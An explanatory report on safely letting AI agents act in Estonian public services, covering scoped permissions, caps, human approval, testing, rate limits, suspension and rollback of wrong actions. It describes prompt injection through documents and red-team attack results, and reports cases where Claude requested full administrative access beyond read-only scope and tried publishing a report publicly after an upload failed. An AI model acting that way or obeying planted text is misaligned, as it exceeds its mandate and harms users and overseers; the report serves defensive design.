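Marta's scope could allow the agent to read her own register entry, prepare one notice for her alone, and submit it by 30 June once she has signed the text. The agent could not register a move for her children, order certificates or pass the task to another agent. If the building register lists two matching flats, the agent would have to ask her.

The table applies this to each call the agent makes to a service. The caps are examples, not Estonian rules.

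| Service call | Type | Data exposed | Worst result | Cap | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch Marta's current entry | Read | Her address, personal code and household | A stranger learns where she and her children live | Her own entry, three times | No |
| Look up the new flat | Read | The address code, perhaps the owner's name | The agent picks the wrong flat | Five lookups in one building | No |
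| Open the tenancy agreement | Read | Rent, signatures, the landlord's bank details | These details reach a third party | One file | Marta selects the file |
| Prepare the notice | Act | The new address | A wrong draft | One draft, for Marta only | No |
| Declare that the contents are true | Sign | The whole notice | A false declaration in Marta's name | One signature, for this text only | Yes, Marta |
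| Submit the notice | Act | The signed notice | A court summons goes to the wrong flat and she misses the hearing | One submission by 30 June | No, if the text is what she signed |
| Check the result | Read | The status of the notice | Someone learns that she is moving | Once an hour | No |
| Order a certificate of residence | Act | An official document with her address | Someone uses it to pose as Marta | Zero | Not in the scope |

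Marta approves the notice when she signs it, so the register must check that the submitted text is identical to the text she signed. Otherwise the agent could change the flat number after she read the notice.

GovStack sorts whole services into three levels of risk and puts address changes in the middle, between bus timetables and welfare grants. At the middle level, the person who delegates must log in with more than a password, and the service must handle repeated requests safely. If a confirmation gets lost, an agent may send the same notice several times, so the service should recognise the repeats and file the notice only once. These levels help an authority decide which services to examine first. But an address change includes both a harmless status check and a declaration that could get Marta punished, so the authority has to rate each call separately.

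### Why an organisation's access rights are too broad

X-Road's access rights belong to organisations, so a tax office that is allowed to look up addresses may be able to look up every resident's. This is less risky with human officials than with agents, because officials work slowly and know that someone may check the log.

Suppose 100 officials each look up 40 addresses a day. An agent making one request a second would match their 4,000 lookups in just over an hour. In about 15 days it could copy the addresses of all 1.3 million people in Estonia without exceeding the tax office's access rights.

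An agent should therefore be allowed to look up only the people in its assigned cases, up to a daily maximum. The tax office can enforce this in its own system, but the register is better protected if it also receives a case number and counts the requests itself.

*AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, explains why ordinary access tokens suit agents poorly. Their designers assumed a person using an application, but an agent may act very often with nobody present, and the risk depends on the task. The draft would put the task, its limits and any required human oversight into the token. It is only a proposal and was due to expire in August 2026, so an authority shouldn't buy a system assuming the draft will become a standard.

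Agents may also ask for more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Although nobody had attacked the system, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, which includes permission to read billing data. An automatic check stopped it.

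### Permissions that become harmful together

Suppose Marta also lets her agent order replacement bank cards, which her bank sends to her registered address. Changing an address and ordering a card are both routine, but if the agent registers the wrong flat and then orders a card, the bank will send it to a stranger.

An agent can cause this kind of problem with read access alone. If an insurer's helpline identifies callers by their personal code and address, an agent that can read both in the population register can pass the check. The table caps certificates of residence at zero for the same reason. Marta doesn't need one to move, and another office may accept it as evidence of her identity.

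An authority can find such combinations by listing what each call returns or changes and what each service accepts as proof, then comparing every call with every other. The eight calls in the table make 56 ordered pairs, and 20 calls would make 380, so a simple program should do the comparing. This also finds longer chains, because each step in a chain is one of the pairs.

The harder problem is that no single service has a record of the whole combination of permissions. The population register has no record of what Marta has allowed at her bank. A delegation service could warn her about risky pairs, but only among the delegations it holds, and it would collect a detailed record of her affairs. Splitting the permissions between two agents doesn't help if the agents exchange data. The World Economic Forum guide sensibly treats agents that work together as one system for authorisation.

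The service that accepts the proof is usually the best place to fix this. The insurer can stop treating an address as proof of identity and ask for a login instead. The bank can refuse to send a card to an address that changed last week unless Marta confirms the order herself.

### When a document redirects the agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences it should follow. A tenancy agreement could contain an instruction to the agent that Marta never gave, perhaps in text she can't see. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

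Developers have made it much harder. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automatic check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's own automatic review and 19.03% without it.

The attacks were new to all the tested models, but the testers had developed them against an older Claude model, and Anthropic paid for the comparison. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026. He said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent a document to 100,000 agents could succeed against about 400 of them.

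Telling the agent never to share documents or file more than one notice doesn't reliably prevent either, because the model has to interpret that instruction along with all the other text it reads. The service has to enforce the limit. If the token covers one change of address for Marta, the register refuses a second notice whatever the agent has read. GovStack gives the example of a database gateway that rejects any request to delete a record before the legal retention period ends. Liivak also argues that smarter agents alone can't prevent actions outside a mandate.

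A service can't control what happens to data after an agent has read it. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to a company drive failed. The best way to protect data that an agent reads is to release less of it. A parking office that needs to know whether Marta lives in its district can get a yes or no from the register without receiving her address. The company running the agent can also restrict where the agent sends data, but the register's operator has to trust the company to do so.

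### What a spending cap guarantees

A hard cap allows an authority to calculate the worst financial loss without knowing how likely an attack is. With a cap of Rs 15,000 per user per month, like the one for software in UPI Circle, and 10,000 delegations, the calculation is:

10,000 × Rs 15,000 = Rs 150 million a month, or about $1.6 million.

It is reasonable to assume that all 10,000 could fail at once. The World Economic Forum guide warns that many agents may share one underlying model, so a single weakness can affect them all. The total is a maximum, and the actual loss would probably be much smaller.

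This bound holds only if the payment system enforces the cap, an attacker cannot raise it or create new delegations, and each user has only one delegation. If users linked the five devices or software profiles that UPI Circle allows and gave each the full limit, the maximum would be Rs 750 million. If the cap resets at the start of each month, an attacker could take two months' limits within two days.

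A daily cap makes quick detection more valuable. With a limit of Rs 1,000 a day, if the operator stops misuse after three days, it costs at most Rs 30 million across the same 10,000 users. The drawback is that a user couldn't let the agent buy anything for more than Rs 1,000.

A spending cap cannot stop an agent from disclosing data, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, and a refund cannot make that address secret again. An authority can still limit how many people a failure affects by restricting which entries each agent can read. If 10,000 agents can each read only their owner's entry, misuse exposes at most those 10,000 entries, including anything they say about other people, whereas a single agent with an organisation's right to read the whole register can expose everyone in it.

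The cap also does not cover false legal records. A limit of one notice per person prevents large numbers of changes, but one wrong notice can send a court summons to the wrong flat. The authority also pays for the correction. If a clerk needs half an hour for each case, correcting 10,000 false notices takes 5,000 hours. GovStack expects repairing an error, including legal costs, to cost more than the automation saved. It gives no figures, and the claim is probably too strong for a simple typing error.

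### Approval and its limits

Marta could approve every call in the table, but people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. In a more worrying controlled experiment, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

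Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check had missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the check. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

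Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Some users who reject a plan may just prefer another approach, but they evidently read it. That supports asking Marta once, about the complete notice, instead of once per call.

She also needs to see what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work with users' files, linked 105 of 290 reports to problems with user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given them enough information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Marta's screen should therefore show who is moving and the new address in full, because she can't check a field that reads "residence code 0417".

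A clear display does not guarantee that people will catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed faulty code when a check failed visibly, but when the code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more certain, but their accuracy hardly changed.

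Both results suggest that the service should look for mistakes before it asks for approval. The population register could warn Marta that nine people already live in the flat, or that the tenancy agreement gives a different number. She would then have something specific to check.

Officials have similar difficulties. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at American nonprofits 45 hard questions about food assistance. Those without a chatbot answered 49% correctly. Chatbot suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised this score by 27 percentage points. But on questions that caseworkers found easy without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also sometimes ignored good advice, scoring only 65% on the hardest questions even when their chatbot was always right.

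People don't always defer to software, though. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match the score. They thought the algorithm relied too much on past data and had too little information about the family's situation. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of social workers, found that human oversight of an algorithm could make decisions more efficient and fairer.

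The difference may be that a social worker often knows things about a family that the algorithm doesn't, whereas someone approving an agent's action may see only what the agent shows them. An approval step is therefore most useful when the person has independent knowledge and few requests to read. Marta, for example, knows where she lives, but a clerk who approves 400 notices a day knows nothing about most of the applicants.

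*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites and refuses some tasks. Microsoft argues for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person for review. The document also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or mislead them with a harmless-looking summary. An authority can test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting requests with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. It has to remove these test requests before they take effect.

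### Testing an agent before giving it authority

A supplier may offer a high benchmark score as evidence that its agent is ready. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such scores give a public authority the information it needs. Drawing on research about public administration and automation, the paper concludes that a useful benchmark should use realistic tasks from public bodies and link them into a process of dependent steps. It should also report what the agent costs and whether it works equally well for different groups.

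A review of more than 1,300 papers, screened mostly with a language model, found no benchmark that met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of the benchmarks reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Eight tested a linked process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, logistics and security.

The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers and found poor agreement on whether a benchmark tested a process. They argue that this doesn't threaten their conclusion, because the model's labels were generally more generous than theirs. But the model was stricter on public-sector relevance, so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because a benchmark had to report both cost and fairness to meet every criterion, and only one did. The study shows only that existing scores can't settle whether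 agents perform badly in public services.

An authority therefore has to test the agent on its own service, with invented residents. For address changes, it should measure:

- how often the agent completes the whole task, from Marta's request to the correct entry in the register
- how often it files a wrong notice, counted separately from tasks it leaves unfinished
- whether it stops and asks when the documents conflict or the form has no truthful option
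- how often it tries something outside its scope, even if the service blocks the attempt
- whether the result changes when someone rewords the request or puts misleading text in a document
- what each correct notice costs, including the time staff spend on corrections
- how the results differ by language, age, disability and type of housing

An agent's average accuracy can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test residents speak Estonian, and the agent handles 891 of their cases correctly. The other 100 speak Russian, and it handles 89 of theirs correctly. The overall score is 98%, but a Russian speaker is 11 times as likely as an Estonian speaker to get a wrong result. As with automated decisions, it takes about 300 cases without a mistake to show that the error rate is probably below 1%. Each group needs its own 300 cases, so testing five groups would take 1,500.

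The same test should also measure how clerks or ordinary applicants do without the agent. People enter wrong flat numbers too, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes than they do may be worth using. Its authority should then cover only the kinds of cases tested, because passing a test on single adults doesn't show that it can register a move for a family with shared custody.

### Oversight after the first approval

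A test result goes out of date when the supplier changes the model or the authority adds a new service. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are set up to notice when this happens. They interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal).

The officials described oversight as a series of separate approvals. Project teams contacted the data protection or security unit when they started a project, used a new kind of data or moved to the next stage. Organisations generally did not treat oversight as continuing work after approval. Only one official's organisation had a body with formal authority over AI. Relations with compliance units were often adversarial, and some teams scaled back their plans before showing them to anyone. Projects went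 better when compliance experts had worked in the team from the start.

This arrangement suits software that changes a few times a year, but an agent can make thousands of choices between two approvals. Schmitz and colleagues identify five areas that need attention: coordination between departments, testing, security, visibility into what agents are doing, and audits. They recommend that departments using an agent do much of the daily oversight, with central coordination.

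Six interviews can't show how common these problems are, even in Germany, and all the participants came from one AI course that Schmitz coordinated. The recommendation also has a practical difficulty. The officials said staff outside the digital units were already overworked and often lacked digital skills. If these employees also have to watch an agent, many may approve whatever it does.

It would help to list the reasons for a new review in the scope itself, so that staff don't have to notice every gradual change. An agent's authority could lapse after six months, or when the supplier replaces the model, someone adds a service call or raises a cap, or corrections exceed an agreed rate. The World Economic Forum guide recommends naming the people who define the agent's role, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise important actions and approve changes. In a small town one person may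 do all of this, and a colleague should at least check any decision to expand the agent's authority.

### Limiting how much an agent can file

Even an agent that stays within its scope can file more than an office can handle. A rate limit caps the number of requests a service accepts in a given period. It also slows a faulty agent, which gives someone time to notice the fault.

A limit on requests should apply to the person the agent represents. Someone can get around a limit on each agent by using several, and a limit on each internet address may block a library or a large company. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* recommends digital identity because it allows a service to count requests per claimant automatically. An accountant with 300 clients can then file 300 returns without looking like an attacker.

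A separate limit for each company that runs agents reduces the harm from errors in software its agents share. If a company's agents normally file 200 address notices a day, the register could pause them at 1,000 and call the company. A busy moving season might trigger the pause by mistake, so somebody has to be available to lift it.

Rate limits don't help when the filings get longer. In the same study, 76 of the 84 cases involved longer or more complex submissions, and 50 involved more submissions. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, describes a similar pattern in Britain. An organisation of local government lawyers said most complaints had become ten times as long, and the longest it knew of had about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record number of freedom of information requests,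 but only 5% more than at the previous peak.

Some British bodies have responded with word limits and fixed templates. These are fairer than fees because they cost poor applicants nothing, but a complicated case may not fit. A service could ask for a one-page summary that states the requested remedy, and accept evidence as attachments. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft replies. Staff would still have to check the facts, and a summary can leave out a crucial sentence.

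A limit must not cause people to lose their legal rights. If Marta's agent reaches its request cap on the last day for an appeal, the service should still record when the appeal arrived, so that it counts as on time even if the authority processes it later.

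## Finding and undoing wrong actions

Limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but it can still make mistakes within them. Suppose Marta's state lets agents file address notices unattended, and her agent registers her at 71 Kase Street instead of number 17. Somebody has to notice the mistake, keep the agent from repeating it, correct the entry, and deal with anything other offices have already done based on the wrong address.

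### Stopping, revoking and reversing

Stopping an agent means halting its software. Revocation withdraws the agent's authority, so that services refuse its further requests. Rollback restores records, money and legal positions, as far as possible, to their state before a wrong action. A supplier that promises an "off switch" may be offering only one of these.

If Marta closes the app, her agent plans no new steps. But a request it has already sent may still be pending at the register, and another copy of the agent on the company's servers may hold a valid token. Revocation invalidates the token, but the wrong address stays in the register until someone corrects it.

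The order matters too, because if a clerk corrects the entry while the agent is still running, the agent may find that the register doesn't match its instructions and refile number 71. It may do the same weeks later if it has stored the wrong number in its memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, classified 435 works and found that rollback was the stage they covered least. It recommends linking every action to the stored records behind it, so that whoever finds a bad record can find the decisions that relied on it.

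An operator can easily reverse an agent's working context by cutting it back to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that changes the agent has made elsewhere are only partly reversible. A product's undo button may therefore restore the conversation but leave the agent's changes in the register.

In October 2026 Estonia's justice and digital ministry had the police and the Internal Security Service cut off from the enforcement register, through which authorities can request people's bank data. The two agencies lost access because they had missed a deadline to connect to the Data Tracker, which shows people who has looked at their data. The tax board and the bailiffs had connected in time and kept their access, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026).

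The Financial Intelligence Unit lost its access to bank data after an inspection found that it had obtained bank statements without an adequate legal basis. Parliament approved rules for restoring this access in October 2026, more than a year later. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports that the finance minister called the interruption too long and disproportionate. The suspension blocked new requests, but it didn't retrieve the statements the unit already had or undo what its staff had learned from them.

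### Suspending thousands of agents at once

When many agents share a fault, an authority may have to suspend all of them, including those working properly. Estonia faced a similar choice in 2017 over the identity cards with weak keys, although the authorities knew of no case of anyone using the weakness to sign as a cardholder.

The state learned of the problem at the end of August and left the cards working while it prepared an update. On the night of 3 November it suspended the certificates. Holders could still use the card as a physical identity document, but they couldn't log in or sign with it until they installed new certificates. Doctors and others who needed the card for work could update first. People who also had Mobile-ID could still log in and sign with that, because it used different keys.

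The two months of preparation shortened the interruption but risked someone exploiting the weakness in the meantime. The suspension applied only to future use, so if an attacker had forged a signature in October, someone would still have had to find the document and challenge it.

A state that lets agents file applications needs the same kind of fallback. If a faulty update affects 10,000 agents on the last day for tax returns, their owners must be able to file some other way or get more time. It also helps if the authority can suspend delegations instead of revoking them, because after a revocation all 10,000 owners would have to sign new ones, even if the supplier fixed the fault within an hour.

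Estonia's planned register of agent codes could serve as such a stop switch, but only if services check the register. A service that looks up a code once a day could keep accepting a suspended agent for almost 24 hours. An agent using a borrowed login presents no code, so the switch wouldn't affect it.

The switch should also have more than one setting. Marta needs to stop her own agent, and the state may need to stop every agent that one company runs or that uses a certain model. Pausing one type of action would often be the least disruptive choice. The population register could refuse address notices from agents for an afternoon and still accept them from people, while the same agents continued to file tax returns.

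Anyone who can stop every agent in the country can also cause serious disruption. The state could require two officials to approve a large suspension, and have the suspension lapse after a day unless they renew it.

### Noticing the mistake

A log of agents' actions should record the agent, its owner, the delegation, the model version, and the data before and after each change. The service signs each log entry and includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so the fingerprints no longer match if anyone later alters or deletes an entry. An X-Road log that holds only metadata would not be enough, because it wouldn't show which address the agent sent.

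Even a perfect log would record Marta's notice as a valid request from an authorised agent. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the notice with another source, such as the tenancy agreement or Marta's knowledge of where she lives.

Random checks can find an error that nobody has reported. Suppose agents file 2,000 notices an hour, 0.5% of them are wrong, and staff compare 100 an hour with the tenancy agreements. The chance that they find at least one wrong notice is:

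- after one hour: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%
- after six hours: 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ = 95%

This assumes that the staff recognise every wrong notice they check. If they miss half, they need twice as many checks to reach the same probability.

The register can also send Marta a message with the full new address. It should use a channel the agent can't control, because an agent that sorts her email might archive the message before she reads it. The owner of the flat at number 71 should get a message too, because the owner is the person most likely to know that Marta doesn't live there. People who don't get such messages may never complain. This probably happened with some of the ration cards that Telangana cancelled with the help of Samagra Vedika.

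### What Estonia's Data Tracker shows

Estonia's Data Tracker, available on the state portal and in the state's app, shows people who has looked at their data in state databases, when and for what purpose. According to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), the minister responsible says the Tracker has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* mentions an application that lets internal auditors monitor their own organisation's queries.

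Joining Andmejälgija has been voluntary, and only 22 of more than 300 databases have joined. On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would make joining compulsory, which now goes to parliament. The final deadline would be the end of 2030, though most databases could probably join within the next year, according to Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*.

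According to the ministry's explanatory memorandum from July, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), the Tracker is neither the only source of such information nor a complete one. The duty to join would cover only databases connected to X-Road, except those that don't hold Estonian personal codes or that exist only to carry out international agreements. During a criminal investigation, an authority could withhold an entry until the restriction ends.

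The Tracker lists queries, so it could show Marta that the tax office fetched her data on Tuesday, but not necessarily that her address had changed on Monday. Once she discovers the mistake, the list could help her work out which offices have the wrong address.

Under the bill, the authority that made a query would normally send the log entry to the Tracker, because it knows why it needed the data. If a private company received the data, the database that released it would send the entry instead. The Tracker would show the name and personal code of whoever made the query. An AI agent has no personal code, so authorities would have to decide how its queries should appear. If they list an agent's query under an official's name, Marta can't tell that software made it, and the official may have to answer for a query the official never saw.

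People could see entries for three years, a period Sepp and colleagues chose to match the time limit for claiming damages from the state. However, that time limit starts when the victim learns, or should have learned, of the damage and who caused it. If a query appears in the Tracker in March 2027 and Marta discovers the damage in March 2029, she can claim until March 2032, but the entry disappears in March 2030. She would do well to save a copy, and an authority that receives a complaint should keep the relevant logs until the dispute is over.

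### Building a way back

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rollback infrastructure" for the tools that void or undo an agent's actions and the means by which people can request this. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Agents may require more of these tools, in more places, and the paper notes that an organisation can benefit from adopting them even if no others do. A public service can use five methods, some of which stop a wrong action before it takes effect.

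The simplest way to prevent duplicate actions is to make requests safe to repeat. The agent attaches a unique number to a notice, such as a change of address, and the register stores the number with its reply. If the same number arrives again, the register returns the stored reply and changes nothing. This fails if the agent generates a new number for each attempt, or if the register deletes the number before the agent tries again. The register should also refuse a request that has an old number but a different address. This method doesn't prevent a single wrong notice, but corrections need it too, because a lost reply could otherwise lead an authority to pay the same refund twice.

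A register with versioned records keeps the old entry when it adds a new one. Each version needs the date the address began to apply and the date the register recorded it. Suppose Marta moved to number 17 on 1 June, the register mistakenly recorded number 71 on 5 June, and a clerk corrected it on 9 June. The register then shows that Marta lived at number 17 on 6 June, and that an office checking her address that day got number 71. A court needs the first fact to establish where she lived, and the second to judge whether an official who sent a letter to the wrong address was at fault.

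Restoring the last good copy can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), using text files that an agent had edited. In all eight cases where a person had changed the file afterwards, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. A tool that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the person's work when the two were in different paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

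A safer method, tested on a database, restored the old value only if the record still contained the agent's value, and did nothing if someone had since changed the record. A population register could apply the same rule and change number 71 back only if the entry still contains 71. The tests were small, used files and tables made for the purpose, and didn't cover two people writing at the same moment, which happens often in a busy register.

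A holding period delays an action so that someone can cancel it before it takes effect. The register could accept Marta's notice on Monday, count it as filed that day for the 14-day deadline, and change her address on Tuesday. Until then, it must not pass the new address to anyone. A hold is useful only if somebody checks the action before the hold ends, so the register should message Marta when it begins.

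A compensating action offsets an earlier action that cannot be erased. A refund returns the money, but both payments stay on the bank statement. Database designers have long used the saga pattern, which pairs each step of a lengthy transaction with one that counteracts it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts this pattern to agents. Its software logs each completed action and, when something fails, first tries again or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions, starting with those for steps that depended on earlier ones. Retrying is safe only if the service recognises repeated requests.

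*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing an agent's work is harder when several agents have worked on the same data, because it may affect the others. It recommends that the operator decide beforehand which actions can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit authorisation for those that can't.

Finally, the authority has to trace the copies of the wrong address. Correcting it in the population register doesn't help Marta if the tax office still uses last week's copy.

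### Correcting one address everywhere

Suppose the agent registered number 71 on Monday at 10:00, and Marta noticed the error on Thursday. By then four other offices had copied the address, and a court had looked it up without storing it.

| Where | What happened by Thursday | Correction | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population register | Number 71 became her official address | Enter number 17 from the date of the move and mark number 71 as an error | The wrong version, in the history |
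| Tax office | Copied the address and posted a tax notice | Replace the copy and send the notice again | A stranger may have read it |
| Vehicle register | Copied the address | Replace the copy | Nothing, if nobody used it |
| Parking office | Copied the address and issued a permit for the wrong zone | Cancel the permit, issue the right one and refund any fine | A few days without a valid permit |
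| Health insurance fund | Copied the address | Replace the copy | Nothing, if nobody used it |
| Court | Looked up the address and posted a summons | Send it again with a new date | A delay, or a missed hearing |

Marta first revokes the agent's permission to file address notices. The clerk can't correct her entry by restoring the previous version, because that version has her address in the town she has left. He needs evidence of the right address, and he has to check whether anyone else has corrected the entry since Monday.

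Next he needs a list of everyone who received the wrong address. Any office that fetched Marta's address between Monday at 10:00 and the correction got number 71, so he can identify these offices from the times of their queries, even if the X-Road log doesn't record the contents. The list won't include copies sent another way, such as in an emailed spreadsheet, or copies that the tax office passed on to a bailiff.

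The order of corrections can also matter. If the clerk corrects the address first, the parking system may fine Marta for holding a permit for a zone where she doesn't live. The parking office should cancel the wrong permit first, or at least pause any fines until her new permit is ready.

Each office then confirms that it has replaced its copy and reports how it used the old one. The vehicle register needs no further work, but the court has to find out whether Marta missed a hearing. Finally, the clerk should look up her address in each system again, because an office may have received the correction without applying it.

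The court's record was the easiest to correct because it held no copy of the address. A state can reduce the work of correcting copies by having offices look up an address when they need it, as X-Road allows. But offices can't do this while the population register is down, and some will also need to keep the address they used so they can prove where they sent a letter.

### Sixty wrong addresses in six hours

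One wrong address is an afternoon's work for a few people. At 2,000 notices an hour and an error rate of 0.5%, agents make 10 errors an hour. If staff discover the problem after six hours:

- 6 × 10 = 60 people have a wrong address
- with a copy in four other registers, 60 × (1 + 4) = 300 records need correcting
- if each of those four copies has itself gone to two more offices, the total is 60 × (1 + 4 + 8) = 780.

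The staff also have to find the 60 errors among 12,000 notices. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 400 hours. If the errors have something in common, such as swapped digits in the house number, a search can narrow the list to a few hundred notices. The search will miss errors with a different cause, so staff should still check a sample of the rest.

A 24-hour hold would have let staff stop all 60 errors, because none would have taken effect by the time they noticed the problem. They could have paused every pending action and would have had no copies to trace. If they had taken 30 hours to notice, agents would have made 300 errors; 60 would have taken effect and 240 would still have been on hold.

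The hold also delays the 11,940 correct notices. A one-day delay doesn't matter to most people, but someone may need the new address registered that afternoon to get a nursery place. The register could let an official release such a notice early. A hold suits changes that are expensive to correct and rarely urgent. It would be a poor choice for an emergency benefit, where a day's delay might do more harm than an occasional wrong payment.

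Somebody has to pay for corrections. Chan and colleagues warn of moral hazard: if mistakes are easy to undo, developers and users have less reason to prevent them, and the cost falls on whoever runs the rollback system. They suggest insurance in which users pay a premium or part of each claim. In a public register, charging people like Marta might discourage them from reporting errors. It seems better to charge the company that runs the agent when the agent's error rate exceeds an agreed level, because the company can do the most to lower that rate.

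### Which actions can be reversed

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of it, the person who acted must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. Marta's entry no longer met the third once another office had fetched it.

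One scheme has five classes of action, ranging from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse, with a separate class for actions that are hard to recover from. Three classes are usually enough for deciding what an agent may do unattended in a public service.

| Class | Example | How to put it right | What remains | May an agent do it unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An agent changes a saved draft of a permit application | Restore the earlier draft | An entry in the log | Yes |
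| Compensable | An agent pays a parking fee twice | Refund one payment | The owner was without the money for some days | Yes, up to a cap |
| Irreversible | An authority's agent sends a health record to the wrong person | Nothing fully does; the authority can apologise and pay damages | A stranger knows about the illness | No, a person should approve it |

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about undoing disclosure, and give an agent that sends out sensitive information as an example of where rollback could help. An authority might get the recipient to delete a file, which is worth doing because it limits further spread. But nobody can verify that the recipient hasn't read or copied it, so Waghmare and Sufi's stricter view is the safer basis for deciding permissions.

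An authority can't tell from an action's name alone whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools on MCP servers. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a selection with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe. Some of the disagreement was over whether to assume that outsiders would see the change. The 57% is a rough figure for one collection of tools and doesn't apply to public services. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to test reversal on the service itself.

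An action's class can also change within hours. The change to Marta's address was reversible until another office fetched the new address. Once the parking office had issued a permit, correcting the mistake required a new permit and perhaps a refund. When the person at number 71 opened Marta's tax notice, part of the harm became irreversible. An authority should therefore classify an action by how far its effects are likely to have spread by the time someone notices a mistake.

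### When a wrong decision still stands

A clerk can quickly change a database field, but the decision recorded there may remain in force. Under Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act, even an unlawful decision is generally valid until the authority revokes it, a court annuls it or it expires. Only very serious and obvious faults make a decision void from the start.

Whoever reverses a decision has to change both its legal status and the database entry, and check that they match. Suppose software wrongly grants a student a scholarship and an official later deletes the entry. The payments stop, but the student still holds a valid decision that entitles her to them. If a court instead annuls the decision but nobody updates the database, the system goes on paying.

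The student may also have relied on the scholarship by turning down a job or signing a lease. Before revoking a favourable decision, and especially before asking for the money back, the authority has to weigh her reliance against the public interest. She has little claim to protection if she gave false information, but she may not have to repay what she has already spent if the mistake came from the authority's software.

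Other people may rely on a decision too. A forest owner with a wrongly issued felling permit hires a contractor, who buys fuel and starts work. The Environmental Board can revoke the permit, but that doesn't restore the trees already felled, and the contractor still wants to be paid. Chan and colleagues expect businesses to resist reversals for a similar reason, since a merchant finds it harder to plan if customers' agents can cancel orders at any time. A fixed reversal period, announced in advance, would help both the merchant and the forest owner. For example, the Board could make the permit valid only after neighbours have had two weeks to object.

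Estonian law doesn't let software reopen a closed case, so if an agent inside an authority has made 60 wrong decisions, an official has to reopen each case. Software can still find the cases, show what changed and draft the letters. The official then considers whether the person affected has relied on the decision, which the database probably doesn't record.

### Robodebt: the cost of reversing late

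Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used conventional software, not AI agents, to look for welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year, but entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and earned nothing in the next 13. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gave A$1,000 for each, so she appeared to have been working while she claimed, and the scheme could demand back money she had been entitled to. The tax record and the division were correct, but the scheme was wrong to treat the average as evidence of what she had earned in a particular fortnight.

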